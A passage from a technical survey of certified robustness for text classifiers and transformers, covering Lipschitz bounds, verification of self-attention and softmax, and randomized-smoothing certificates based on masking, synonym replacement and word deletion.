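4. The last layer contributes the size of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives G. An ordinarily trained classifier has a G far too large to be useful. In one SST test, such a model had 87.2% clean accuracy, but its G was 129 and none of its decisions could be certified. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. In the same test, this reduced clean accuracy to 66.6% and raised certified accuracy to 7.2%. A classifier that always gave the same label would have scored 55.7%.

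The main experiments used one convolutional layer that read single characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried three ways of measuring vector length, and the table gives results for the one with the best LipsLev result at one edit. The exhaustive and interval columns are also for one edit.

| Test set | Clean accuracy | Exhaustive check | Interval bounds | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
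| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts. In a run on 1,000, LipsLev certified 88.93% at one edit and 4.27% at ten.

LipsLev needs a single pass through the network, which took less than 0.02 seconds per text. The interval method had to process every one-edit variant of a text, up to 85,686 on AG News, before forming its intervals, so it took as long as the exhaustive check and certified less. It took between about 1,100 and 165,000 times as long as LipsLev, a smaller gap than the "4 to 7 orders of magnitude" that Abad Rocamora and colleagues claim. The accuracy comparison also puts interval bounds at a disadvantage, because certified training over so many variants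 was impractical and the networks had been trained for LipsLev instead.

Checking every variant of a text is exact and takes seconds or minutes at one edit, but it ran out of time at two or more. LipsLev is therefore mainly useful at two or more edits, although its certificates at that range are weak except on Fake-News. On AG News at two edits, it certified 13.93% of items, while 46.47% were still correctly classified under an attack.

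Adding convolutional layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy. Transformers raise further problems. Their tokenisers merge characters before the text reaches the network, so a verifier would also need to bound how far one edit can change the tokens. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so a method that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants has no value to use for that layer.

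## Bounding what self-attention can do

Self-attention can be certified even though it has no finite Lipschitz constant, because a certificate needs bounds only over S(x). If S(x) is bounded, so is every quantity inside the transformer, and bound propagation can compute bounds on each one. The difficulty is keeping those bounds tight. Most of the verifiers below define S(x) as a small ball around the token vectors in embedding space, so their certificates rarely cover replacing one word with another.

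Self-attention multiplies each token's vector by the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between two tokens is the scaled dot product of one's query and the other's key. A softmax turns a token's scores into weights a₁, a₂, …, and the token's output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …. Each layer runs several copies of this operation, called heads, in parallel.

A linear layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but an attention head multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, because changing one word can change its query, key and value and the attention weights at the same time. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each query holds 64 numbers. For a 20-token prompt, a verifier has to bound about 1.9 million products of a query number and a key number, and as many products of an attention weight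 and a value number.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they believed to be the first verifier for transformers. They had to handle the multiplication of uncertain quantities, which they called "cross-nonlinearity", and "cross-position dependency", where each token's vector also depends on the other tokens after one layer.

### Two planes around a product

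CROWN encloses a ReLU between two lines, and Shi and colleagues enclose a product between two planes. Take one number q from a query, between 1 and 2, and one number k from a key, between 3 and 5. Neither q − 1 nor k − 3 can be negative, so (q − 1)(k − 3) ≥ 0, which rearranges to qk ≥ 3q + k − 3. In the same way, (q − 1)(5 − k) ≥ 0 gives qk ≤ 5q + k − 5. Together,

**3q + k − 3 ≤ qk ≤ 5q + k − 5.**

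| q | k | Lower plane | True product | Upper plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

The lower plane touches the product wherever q = 1 or k = 3. Its error is (q − 1)(k − 3), which reaches a maximum of 2 at q = 2 and k = 5. The upper plane touches the product wherever q = 1 or k = 5, and its error reaches a maximum of 2 at q = 2 and k = 3. In general, the largest error of each plane is the width of q's interval times the width of k's, so halving both intervals reduces it to a quarter.

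If q and k vary independently, the planes give the range [3, 10], which is no better than multiplying the end points. They help when both factors depend on the same input. Suppose the attacker controls a single number t between −1 and 1, with q = 1.5 + 0.5t and k = 4 − t. The true product is 6 + 0.5t − 0.5t², which lies between 5 and 6.125. Substituting t into the planes gives

**5.5 + 0.5t ≤ qk ≤ 6.5 + 1.5t,**

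and therefore the range [5, 8]. The lower limit is exact, and the upper one is too high by almost 2.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope also represents dependence on shared inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along fixed directions, called generators, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. In the example, q has centre 1.5 and generator 0.5, k has centre 4 and generator −1, and the same factor t scales both generators. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope.

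A zonotope has no squared terms, so the verifier has to approximate products. The term −0.5t² lies between −0.5 and 0, so the verifier can replace it with −0.25 + 0.25e, where e is a new factor between −1 and 1. The product then becomes 5.75 + 0.5t + 0.25e, with the range [5, 6.5]. This range is tighter than the one from the two planes, but each replacement adds a factor that the verifier has to track through later layers.

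In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues built the transformer verifier DeepT on a variant of the zonotope, which Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call a multi-norm zonotope in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. It can limit the total size of a group of factors as well as the size of each one, which matters when the threat model is an ℓ2 ball. If a word vector has 512 numbers and the attacker may move it a total distance r, separate limits on each number give a box whose corners lie 22.6r from the centre.

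### Combining two planes

Each product has a second pair of planes that touch it along the other two edges. For q in [1, 2] and k in [3, 5], the second upper plane is 3q + 2k − 6, which is exact where q = 2 or k = 3. In terms of t, this plane is 6.5 − 0.5t, which gives an upper limit of 7 instead of 8.

The lower of the two upper planes is always the better bound at a given point, but taking the minimum produces a bent surface, and propagating every combination of pieces through the network would take exponential time. Liu and colleagues write the minimum of two planes A and B as

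**min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B).**

They then replace the ReLU with its lower line, which can have any slope α from 0 to 1, as α-CROWN does for a neuron. The result, (1 − α)A + αB, is a mixture of the two planes. It is also a plane, and it is a valid bound for every α in that range. In the example, setting α = 0.75 cancels the t terms and gives an upper limit of 6.5, which is lower than either plane gives alone.

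Their verifier, BuFFeT, has two versions. One tunes all the slopes by gradient descent on the final margin. The other uses the area rule from image verification to pick 0 or 1 for each product, depending on whether A − B can go further below zero or above it. In Liu and colleagues' printed formulas, these two distances are always equal, because A − B ranges from minus the product of the interval widths to plus that product. The choice of plane therefore depends on how the program breaks ties, unless it computes a tighter range than the formulas give.

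Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers, eight of them standard transformers with one to six layers and two based on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. Each had 140 verification tasks, 1,400 in total. In each task, the attacker could move one word's vector within an ℓ1 ball, and the verifier searched for the largest radius it could certify. On one-layer models, BuFFeT did about as well as the method of Shi and colleagues. On six-layer models, BuFFeT's rule-based version certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the older method's, and its tuned version up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, BuFFeT's radii were up to about 2.7 times as large. The tuned version did worse than the older method in only one task.

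The table gives the average time in seconds to find a radius, on two graphics processors.

| Classifier | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, rule | BuFFeT, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, SST | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| Six layers, SST | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| Six layers, Yelp | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| TinyBERT, SST | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |
| TinyBERT, Yelp | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

Tuning takes 34 to 97 times as long as the older method. Liu and colleagues note that this ratio does not grow with the number of layers, because each tuning step takes about as long as one run of the older method.

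*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Pei Huang, Dennis Wei and colleagues, AAAI 2026) belongs to the same family. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, groups it with the verifiers of Shi and Bonaert, which bound the product and the softmax separately and give no guarantee of how loose the resulting bounds are.

### The softmax and layer normalisation

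Given bounds on the attention scores, a verifier can compute exact bounds on each softmax weight. A token's weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower bound and all other scores are at their upper bounds. If two tokens have scores anywhere between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

The next step loses most of the precision. Suppose the two tokens' values are 10 and 8. Because the weights sum to one, the output always lies between 8.54 and 9.46. Interval arithmetic doesn't enforce that constraint, so it allows both weights to be 0.73 or both to be 0.27, giving a range of 4.8 to 13.2. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore build the constraint into their bounds in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*.

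Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, tightened the bounds on the softmax. On three digit classifiers with self-attention, linear versions of their bounds certified significantly more of 500 test images than the older linear bounds. They used existing methods for the products in self-attention, because products are hard to express in a convex optimisation problem. Another approach replaces the softmax with sparsemax, a similar function for which a solver can find the exact worst case, but Liu and colleagues note that this method scales less well.

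Layer normalisation adds another nonlinear step. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, so each output depends on the whole vector. The eight standard transformers in the BuFFeT tests leave out the division, which makes them easier to verify than the usual design.

For normalisation that includes division by the standard deviation, Zhang and colleagues use a limit that holds for every input. After normalisation and before the learned rescaling, no number in a vector of length d can exceed √(d − 1) in size. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the limit is 27.7, while a typical number has a size of about 1. The limit is loose, but it stops errors from growing indefinitely. On a small two-layer transformer with a large perturbation, their output bounds were 4,481 wide on average without either the normalisation limit or the constraint on the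 weights, and 7.6 wide with both.

### Why the product is the hard part

Ataei shows that the softmax is not what makes exact verification of an attention head hard. If the values are fixed and each score can vary independently within its own interval, a program can find the largest output by sorting the tokens by value. Raising a token's score increases the output if the token's value is above the output and decreases it if the value is below. The output is therefore largest when the highest-valued tokens have scores at their upper limits and the rest have scores at their lower limits. For n tokens, the program has to check only n + 1 ways to divide the sorted list.

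However, scores do not vary independently, because the attacker moves tokens and each score is the product of a query and a key. Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard even for one head with two tokens, if one token supplies the query and each can vary within a box. The proof fixes the values, so all the difficulty comes from the score.

The proof encodes the maximum-cut problem, which is to split a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each coordinate of one token represents a node and is +1 or −1 depending on the node's group. For every edge, the head's weights compute the difference between the coordinates of its two end nodes, once in each order. If the edge runs between the groups, the differences are 2 and −2, and the other token's coordinates, also +1 or −1, can make both contributions positive, so that the edge adds 4 to the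 score. An edge inside a group adds nothing.

The largest score is therefore four times the maximum cut. For a triangle it is 8, since any split cuts at most two of the three edges. Coordinates between −1 and +1 cannot produce a higher score, because a product of this kind reaches its maximum at corners of the boxes. Finding the worst case of every such head is therefore at least as hard as maximum cut, which is NP-hard.

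Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even bound the worst output to within 1/200 of the output's range for every head in which the attacker can move the score by between 1.12 and 2. These results depend on the inputs lying in boxes. For two tokens in balls centred on zero, again with fixed values, the worst case is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open the cases of balls with more tokens or with varying values.

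### Cases with an exact answer

If the query is fixed, each score depends on only one token. The head's output is then a ratio of two sums, Σeˢh / Σeˢ, where s is a token's score and h is its value in the direction of interest. The output can be at least λ exactly when the attacker can make Σeˢ(h − λ) at least zero. Each token has its own term in this sum, so the verifier can choose the worst option for each token separately.

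In the following example, the first word is fixed and the other two each have one synonym.

| Word | Option | eˢ | h | eˢ(h − 2) | eˢ(h − 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | fixed | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2.2 |
| Second | original | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Second | synonym | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Third | original | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Third | synonym | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 |

At λ = 2, the largest sum is −2 + 3 + 0 = 1, so the output can exceed 2. At λ = 2.2, it is −2.2 + 2.4 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the output cannot reach 2.2. Repeatedly halving the interval between 2 and 2.2 converges to the exact maximum, 2.167, which the attacker reaches by using both synonyms.

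When the query can change too, the same method handles listed substitutions by solving one fixed-query problem for each word that could supply the query. For a sentence of 20 words with eight synonyms each, the verifier computes about 1,500 scores, although the list allows 1.2 × 10¹⁹ sentences. The saving applies to a head that reads the words directly, because after the first layer each token's vector depends on many words, and the number of possible vectors at each position grows with the number of sentences.

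### A tighter bound for one head

Ataei gives an approximate certificate, with guaranteed accuracy, for a query that varies within a ball or box. It links each token's weight to its value, because bounding them separately can combine a high weight and a high value that never occur together. Suppose one token has score t and value 2 − t, with t between −1 and 1, and the only other token has score 0 and value 0. The first token's weight is at most 0.73 and its value is at most 3, so separate bounds give an upper bound of 2.19 on the output. The true maximum is 1, at t = 0, because raising the weight lowers the value.

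Ataei's method introduces a new variable for each product of uncertain quantities, such as a weight times the movement of a token. It arranges these variables in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that all true products satisfy. An exponential cone constraint represents the exponential in the softmax exactly from below, and a straight line bounds it from above. For small perturbations, the error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter, while the output's range only halves.

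CROWN and similar methods bound one operation at a time, so they add up worst cases that cannot all happen together. If a token starts at zero and an attacker can move it a distance ρ, the sum of its squared coordinates can reach at most ρ². Bounding each square separately allows ρ² for every coordinate, which adds up to 768ρ² for a token in GPT-2 small. The variance in layer normalisation is a similar sum, and Ataei calculates that separate bounds overestimate its second-order part by a factor of 767 in GPT-2 small. Tuning the slopes of the linear bounds does not remove this error.

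Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts. The attacker could move each token's vector, after layer normalisation, by up to a given percentage of its length. The table shows the median error of each bound for the fifth token of the prompt, as a share of the output's true range of movement. An error of 1 means the bound overshoots by as much as the output can move.

| Query | Movement | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
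|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 5.7 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.2 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| Varying | 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| Varying | 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The conic certificate was tighter than both versions of CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei measured the errors against the exact worst case when the query was fixed, and against the worst case that a search could find when it varied. The true errors for a varying query may therefore be slightly smaller than the table shows.

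The extra precision takes far more time. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, while the conic certificate took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 with a varying one. For the thirteenth token, a single solution took a median of 382 seconds. The scores in GPT-2 are also very sensitive to token movement. The certificate is most accurate only for movements below about 0.4% of a token's length, and at 1% most heads fall into a range where every method Ataei tried on small artificial heads was loose.

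### Certifying what a head attends to

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what individual parts of a model do, usually by examining one input at a time. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a finding from one input also holds for nearby inputs. They mainly test whether an attention head gives its largest weight to the same token throughout a small ball around the input.

This test does not require bounds on the softmax, because the token with the highest score always gets the largest weight. The verifier only has to prove that no other token's score can exceed that token's score. Zhang and colleagues represent the scores with polynomial zonotopes, which keep squared and mixed terms. In the example with t, this representation stores the product exactly, as 6 + 0.5t − 0.5t².

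The tests covered BERT-tiny (a small version of BERT) and two sizes of GPT-2, and allowed every number in every token's vector to change by up to ε. The table gives the share of cases in which each method found that the most-attended token stays the same. The attack column gives the share in which an attack failed to change which token was most attended.

| Model and layer | ε | Polynomial zonotopes | CROWN | Intervals | Attack |
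|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 90.9% |

Only the first-layer result for polynomial zonotopes is a proof. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation and add an allowance for its error. They estimate that error from 30 sampled points and enlarge it by a safety factor. A point they did not sample could have an error larger than this allowance, so the method lacks the soundness a certificate requires.

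Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe all their results as sound because a formula for a guaranteed error limit exists, although they did not use it for the reported rates. In their comparison on a four-layer artificial transformer, the sampled allowance was at most 1.33% of the guaranteed one, so a strict version would probably certify far fewer cases. They also report that attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, but this does not prove that none exists.

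The results for complete models use the same sampled allowance. On BERT-tiny, the predicted sentiment stayed the same in 95% of cases at ε = 0.002. On GPT-2 small, the most likely next token stayed ahead of the rest of the top 20 in 45 of 50 cases. It stayed ahead of the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in 20 of 50.

The first-layer method produced a more reliable finding about two heads of GPT-2 small. An earlier interpretability study had labelled both as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to a previous occurrence of the same word. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 prompts with a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, they could certify that one head kept its target on all 60 prompts, and the other on only one. They say that inspecting single inputs would miss this difference, but part of it was already visible on the unaltered prompts, where the first head passed their check on all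 60 and the second on only 36.

All of these changes are much smaller than a word replacement. Zhang and colleagues put an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 at only 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token.

### From one head to a whole model

Neither a bound on one attention head nor a certificate for a small sentiment classifier is a bound on a chat model. A head's output passes through the rest of its layer and into later heads, whose inputs vary together in ways that a separate ball around each token does not describe. Ataei measured the effect on part of this path, from one token at the start of a GPT-2 layer to the input of a head in the next layer. The predicted overestimate from bounding operations separately was a median of 140 times for the part of the change that a linear approximation misses. CROWN's actual bounds were looser than that prediction.

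The certificates for the sentiment classifiers cover every layer, but only for two possible labels and small changes to one word's vector. They do not cover the successive token choices in a chat model's reply.

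## Random masking, replacement and deletion of words

The certificate from randomised smoothing depends only on how often the model gives each answer on noisy inputs. It needs no bounds on self-attention, so the method works with much larger models than the transformer verifiers can handle. But Gaussian noise can't be added to a word, so most smoothing methods for text mask, replace or delete words at random.

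### The worst base model as a knapsack problem

The Gaussian certificate for images came from finding the base model that does worst on noisy copies of the attacked image. For texts, Chen and colleagues describe the same search as a fractional knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses how much of each item to put in a bag.

Write p(z|x) for the probability that the noise turns the text x into z, and f(z) for the base model's score on z, which is 1 for the wanted answer and 0 for any other. The clean probability p_A is the sum of f(z)p(z|x) over all noisy texts z. If the attacker replaces x with x′, the sum becomes f(z)p(z|x′). The verifier knows p_A but not f, so it computes

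**p_adv = the smallest possible Σ f(z)p(z|x′), given that Σ f(z)p(z|x) = p_A.**

The verifier solves a fractional knapsack problem to choose noisy texts z whose total probability under p(z|x) is exactly p_A and whose total probability under p(z|x′) is as small as possible. It sorts the texts by the ratio p(z|x′)/p(z|x) and adds them from the lowest ratio upwards, taking only a fraction of the last one so that the total under p(z|x) equals p_A.

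Suppose the text is the single word "good" and the vocabulary has three words. The noise keeps the word with probability 0.6 and changes it to each of the other two with probability 0.2. The attacker replaces "good" with "bad", and p_A is 0.9.

| Noisy text | Weight | Cost | Ratio | Share packed | Weight added | Cost added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 | all | 0.6 | 0.2 |
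| fine | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | all | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| bad | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | half | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.9** | **0.7** |

Every base model with a clean probability of 0.9 therefore gives the wanted answer on at least 70% of the noisy copies of "bad". No method can prove a higher percentage from p_A alone, because the packed bag describes a possible base model that gives the wanted answer on exactly 70%.

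That worst model gives "bad" a score of one half. If the base model can output only 0 or 1, the verifier can pack only whole items, and Chen and colleagues require the packed items to weigh at least p_A in total. In the example, the weight reaches 0.9 only when all three items are packed, so p_adv rises to 1. Solving this version can take exponential time, and Chen and colleagues used the fractional version for all their reported certificates.

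A longer text has too many noisy versions to list, but the verifier can group those with the same ratio and treat each group as one item. For masking and uniform replacement, it also doesn't have to search over attacked texts, because all those with the same number of replaced tokens produce the same groups.

### Masking each token

Suppose the noise hides each token independently with probability β, and the attacker has replaced d tokens. If the noise hides all d of them, the original and attacked texts produce the same noisy copies with the same probability. These copies have a ratio of 1 and a total weight of βᵈ. Every other copy of the original shows at least one word that the attacker replaced, so the attacked text cannot produce it. Those copies have a ratio of 0 and a total weight of 1 − βᵈ.

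The worst base model gives as many of its correct answers as possible on the copies with ratio 0, since they don't help on the attacked text. That leaves

**p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − βᵈ).**

The table applies this formula with p_A at 0.99. A certificate requires p_adv to exceed one half.

| Masking probability β | Average visible tokens out of 20 | Replaced tokens certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 0 |
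| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 13 |

At a masking probability of β = 0.9, replacing six words gives 0.99 − (1 − 0.531) = 0.521, which is above the threshold of 0.5, but replacing a seventh lowers the result to 0.468. At β = 0.1, replacing one word already lowers it to 0.09. No masking probability of one half or less can certify anything at this threshold, because the changed word is visible in at least half of the copies. A useful certificate therefore needs a classifier that still works when most words are hidden.

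*RobustMask* (2025) extends masking to models that rank documents. It argues that the defence works because a few of the attacker's words are usually not enough to fool a model. The certificate formula is based on the more pessimistic assumption that a single visible change can always flip the answer, so a masked classifier may withstand many more replacements than its certificate covers.

### Which tasks tolerate heavy masking

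*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RanMASK, which applies Levine and Feizi's pixel-hiding method to words. It hides a fixed share of the text instead of deciding separately whether to hide each word. If it leaves exactly two words of a 20-word text visible and p_A is 0.99, it certifies five replacements, while independent masking at the same rate certifies six. The replacements can be any words, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's synonym list.

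On AG News, RanMASK certified more than half of the texts against any change of five words. On SST-2, a version of the SST film-review sentences, it certified more than half against any change of only two words. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's results on AG News by masking rate. The table's last column gives the largest number of replacements the masking formula allows even when p_A is 1.

| Words masked | Accuracy | Reported median radius | Limit from the formula |
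|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |

The radii reported at masking rates of 70% and below can't be guarantees based on the vote alone. With 40% of the words masked, one changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, and a base model could give the same wrong label on all of them. *MaskPure* also reports a median radius of 1 for its own method with only 10% masked. The RanMASK results at 80% and 90% are within the limit, and they show that a topic classifier can still be right 91% of the time with 90% of the words masked.

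Chen and colleagues explain why some texts tolerate random masking better than others. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose removal leaves nothing in the text to support the label. Masking hides all K of these tokens with probability βᴷ. If the model never predicts the label in that case, then p_A is at most 1 − βᴷ.

In "The film was good fun", only "good" and "fun" express the sentiment, so K is 2. Masking 90% of the words hides both in 81% of copies, so p_A is no higher than 0.19. For p_A to reach 0.99, K must be at least 44. This limit doesn't apply to positive reviews if the classifier always answers "positive" when all the sentiment words are masked, but that makes negative reviews harder to certify.

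Masking suits topic classification because names, places and technical terms throughout a news item can each reveal its subject. Longer texts are also more likely to retain some of this evidence. At 90% masking, an average of two words stay visible in a 20-word text, compared with 20 in a 200-word text. However, a long text whose label depends on one sentence still has a small K.

### Replacing words at random

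Uniform replacement changes each token with probability β to a different token, chosen uniformly from the rest of the vocabulary. In the one-word example, it gave a p_adv of 0.7 at β = 0.4. Masking "good" with the same β and p_A gives only 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Random replacement does better because it can turn "bad" back into "good", while masking cannot restore a word the attacker removed.

This advantage nearly vanishes with a realistic vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, because the noise almost never produces the attacker's word or the original one. In the example, p_adv falls from 0.7 to 0.300008.

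For longer texts, the verifier groups noisy copies by two counts over the d attacked positions. It counts the positions where the copy differs from the original, i, and those where it differs from the attacked text, j. If α is the probability of changing a token to one particular other token, every copy in a group has the ratio (α/(1 − β))^(j − i). The verifier then needs the total weight of each group, which is

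**C(d, i) × C(i, d − j) × (V − 2)^(i + j − d) × αⁱ(1 − β)^(d − i),**

where V is the vocabulary size. The first factor counts the ways to choose the i changed positions, the second counts the ways to choose which of them now hold the attacker's word, and the third counts the possible words at the rest.

Chen and colleagues proved that, for the same p_A and a β of at most 1 − 1/V, uniform replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking. The two certificates converge as the vocabulary grows without limit. The comparison assumes equal clean probabilities, which a real classifier may not have. Masking shows which words are missing, but random replacements look like ordinary words and can mislead the classifier. In tests on harmful requests, the two kinds of noise gave similar radii.

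### Noise made of synonyms

If the attacker may use only listed synonyms, the noise can also consist of swapping in related words, which disturbs the text much less. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) introduced this method. It gives each word a list of up to 100 related words, including the word itself, and replaces every word in the text with a random entry from its list.

The certificate depends on how much the noise lists of a word and its synonyms overlap. If "good" and "great" have lists of 100 words with 97 in common, 97% of the noise still comes from the shared entries when an attacker swaps one for the other. For each word, SAFER finds the synonym with the smallest overlap, then multiplies these overlaps across the text to get Q. No combination of synonym swaps can change any label's probability by more than 1 − Q, which is the masking formula with Q in place of βᵈ.

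If ten words have synonyms and each has an overlap of 0.97, Q is 0.74, and a two-label classifier needs a p_A above 0.76 for a certificate. If the overlaps are 0.8, Q is 0.11 and no certificate is possible. Words without synonyms have an overlap of 1 and don't reduce Q.

The noise lists come from chains of synonyms. If a chain links at most 100 words, they all share the same list, so swapping them doesn't affect the noise. Larger lists increase the overlap but also bring in words with different meanings. The table shows the effect for a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, where the attacker could replace every word that has a synonym.

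| Maximum list size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With BERT as the base model, SAFER's certified accuracy rose to 87.35%, compared with 79.74% for the interval method of Jia and colleagues with a convolutional network. On Amazon reviews, SAFER with a convolutional network certified 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for the interval method.

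These figures depend heavily on the synonym lists. Zhao and colleagues tested SAFER with the larger lists of Jia and colleagues. With BERT, SAFER certified 69.20% of IMDB reviews, barely more than the interval method did with its small network. On Yelp, SAFER certified 80.63%, about three points less than the interval method.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing), adds Gaussian noise to an internal representation of the text. Its certificate has two parts:

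1. A shallow convolutional encoder turns the text into a vector. Interval bounds give a limit D on how far any allowed substitutions can move that vector.
2. The program adds Gaussian noise to the vector and passes it through a decoder to BERT. The vote over many noisy vectors gives a certified ℓ2 radius R, as for images. If R is at least D, no allowed substitution can change the label.

Training penalises the model whenever D comes too close to R or exceeds it. The encoder therefore learns to adjust its scale, so the amount of noise matters little. Increasing σ from 0.5 to 4 changed certified accuracy on Yelp by at most 0.33 points.

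CISS certified 90.58% of Yelp reviews and 76.45% of IMDB reviews, using 30,000 noisy vectors per review and an error probability of 0.1%. Its name comes from the argument that noise removes the influence of writing style, which can be correlated with the label without causing it. The certificate doesn't depend on that argument, and it covers only the listed substitutions. The method also resisted paraphrases and insertions in experiments.

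Text-CRS, a 2024 method, also smooths in embedding space, but it changes word order as well as word vectors. According to Huang and colleagues, its certificates cover reorderings and ℓ2 changes to the vectors, but usually do not cover even a single word edit.

### Deleting words

Masking can't certify against insertions because a masked text keeps its length. Deletion avoids this problem because texts of different lengths can become identical after losing words. RS-Del, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, deletes each token with a fixed probability ψ and takes a majority vote. It was effective at detecting malware, and *CERT-ED* uses the same noise to classify text.

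If the attacker inserts r words, the noise deletes all of them with probability ψʳ and leaves an ordinary noisy copy of the original. The probability on the attacked text is therefore at least ψʳ times the clean probability. The same reasoning covers the other edits. The table gives the number of edits certified when ψ is 0.9 and p_A is 0.99.

| Attack | Lower limit on p_adv | Edits certified |
|---|---|---|
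| Replace r words | p_A − (1 − ψʳ) | 6 |
| Insert r words | ψʳ × p_A | 6 |
| Delete r words | 1 − (1 − p_A)/ψʳ | 37 |

The limit for replacements is the same as for masking. At these settings, any mixture of six edits is also safe, so random deletion covers insertions and deletions without reducing the radius. But the classifier loses information about where words are missing, which can lower p_A.

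A single deletion rate doesn't suit texts of very different lengths. AdaptDel (Huang et al., 2025) raises the rate for longer texts so that about the same number of words survive. If the average text has 100 words and the minimum deletion rate is 0.9, AdaptDel keeps about ten words of any text of at least average length. For a 400-word text, the rate rises to 0.975. If p_A is still 0.99, the limit for replacements alone rises from 6 to 26.

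Insertions make the proof harder because they change the text's length and therefore its deletion rate. The ratio between the attacked and clean probabilities then depends on how many words remain after deletion. The verifier groups noisy copies by this number and solves another knapsack problem. It repeats the calculation for every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to the radius.

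Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel and AdaptDel+ with the language model RoBERTa on Yelp and IMDB reviews, spam emails and unreliable news. AdaptDel+ uses training data to choose how many words to keep for each text length. The two versions increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average compared with RanMASK and *CERT-ED*, and clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. On Yelp, most of the gain came from the longest quarter of the reviews.

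They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This is equivalent to only about five more edits at the rate in the earlier spam tests, where a radius of six replacements covered about 10³⁷ texts, or roughly six orders of magnitude per edit.

### Synonym smoothing with GPT-3.5

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it can be used with commercial language models whose weights are secret. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply it to GPT-3.5 in *CluCERT*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference. For each input, their program works in four steps:

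1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The program picks words at random and replaces them with synonyms, mainly from WordNet, to produce 1,000 noisy copies.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. GPT-3.5 answers each remaining copy, and the most common answer wins.

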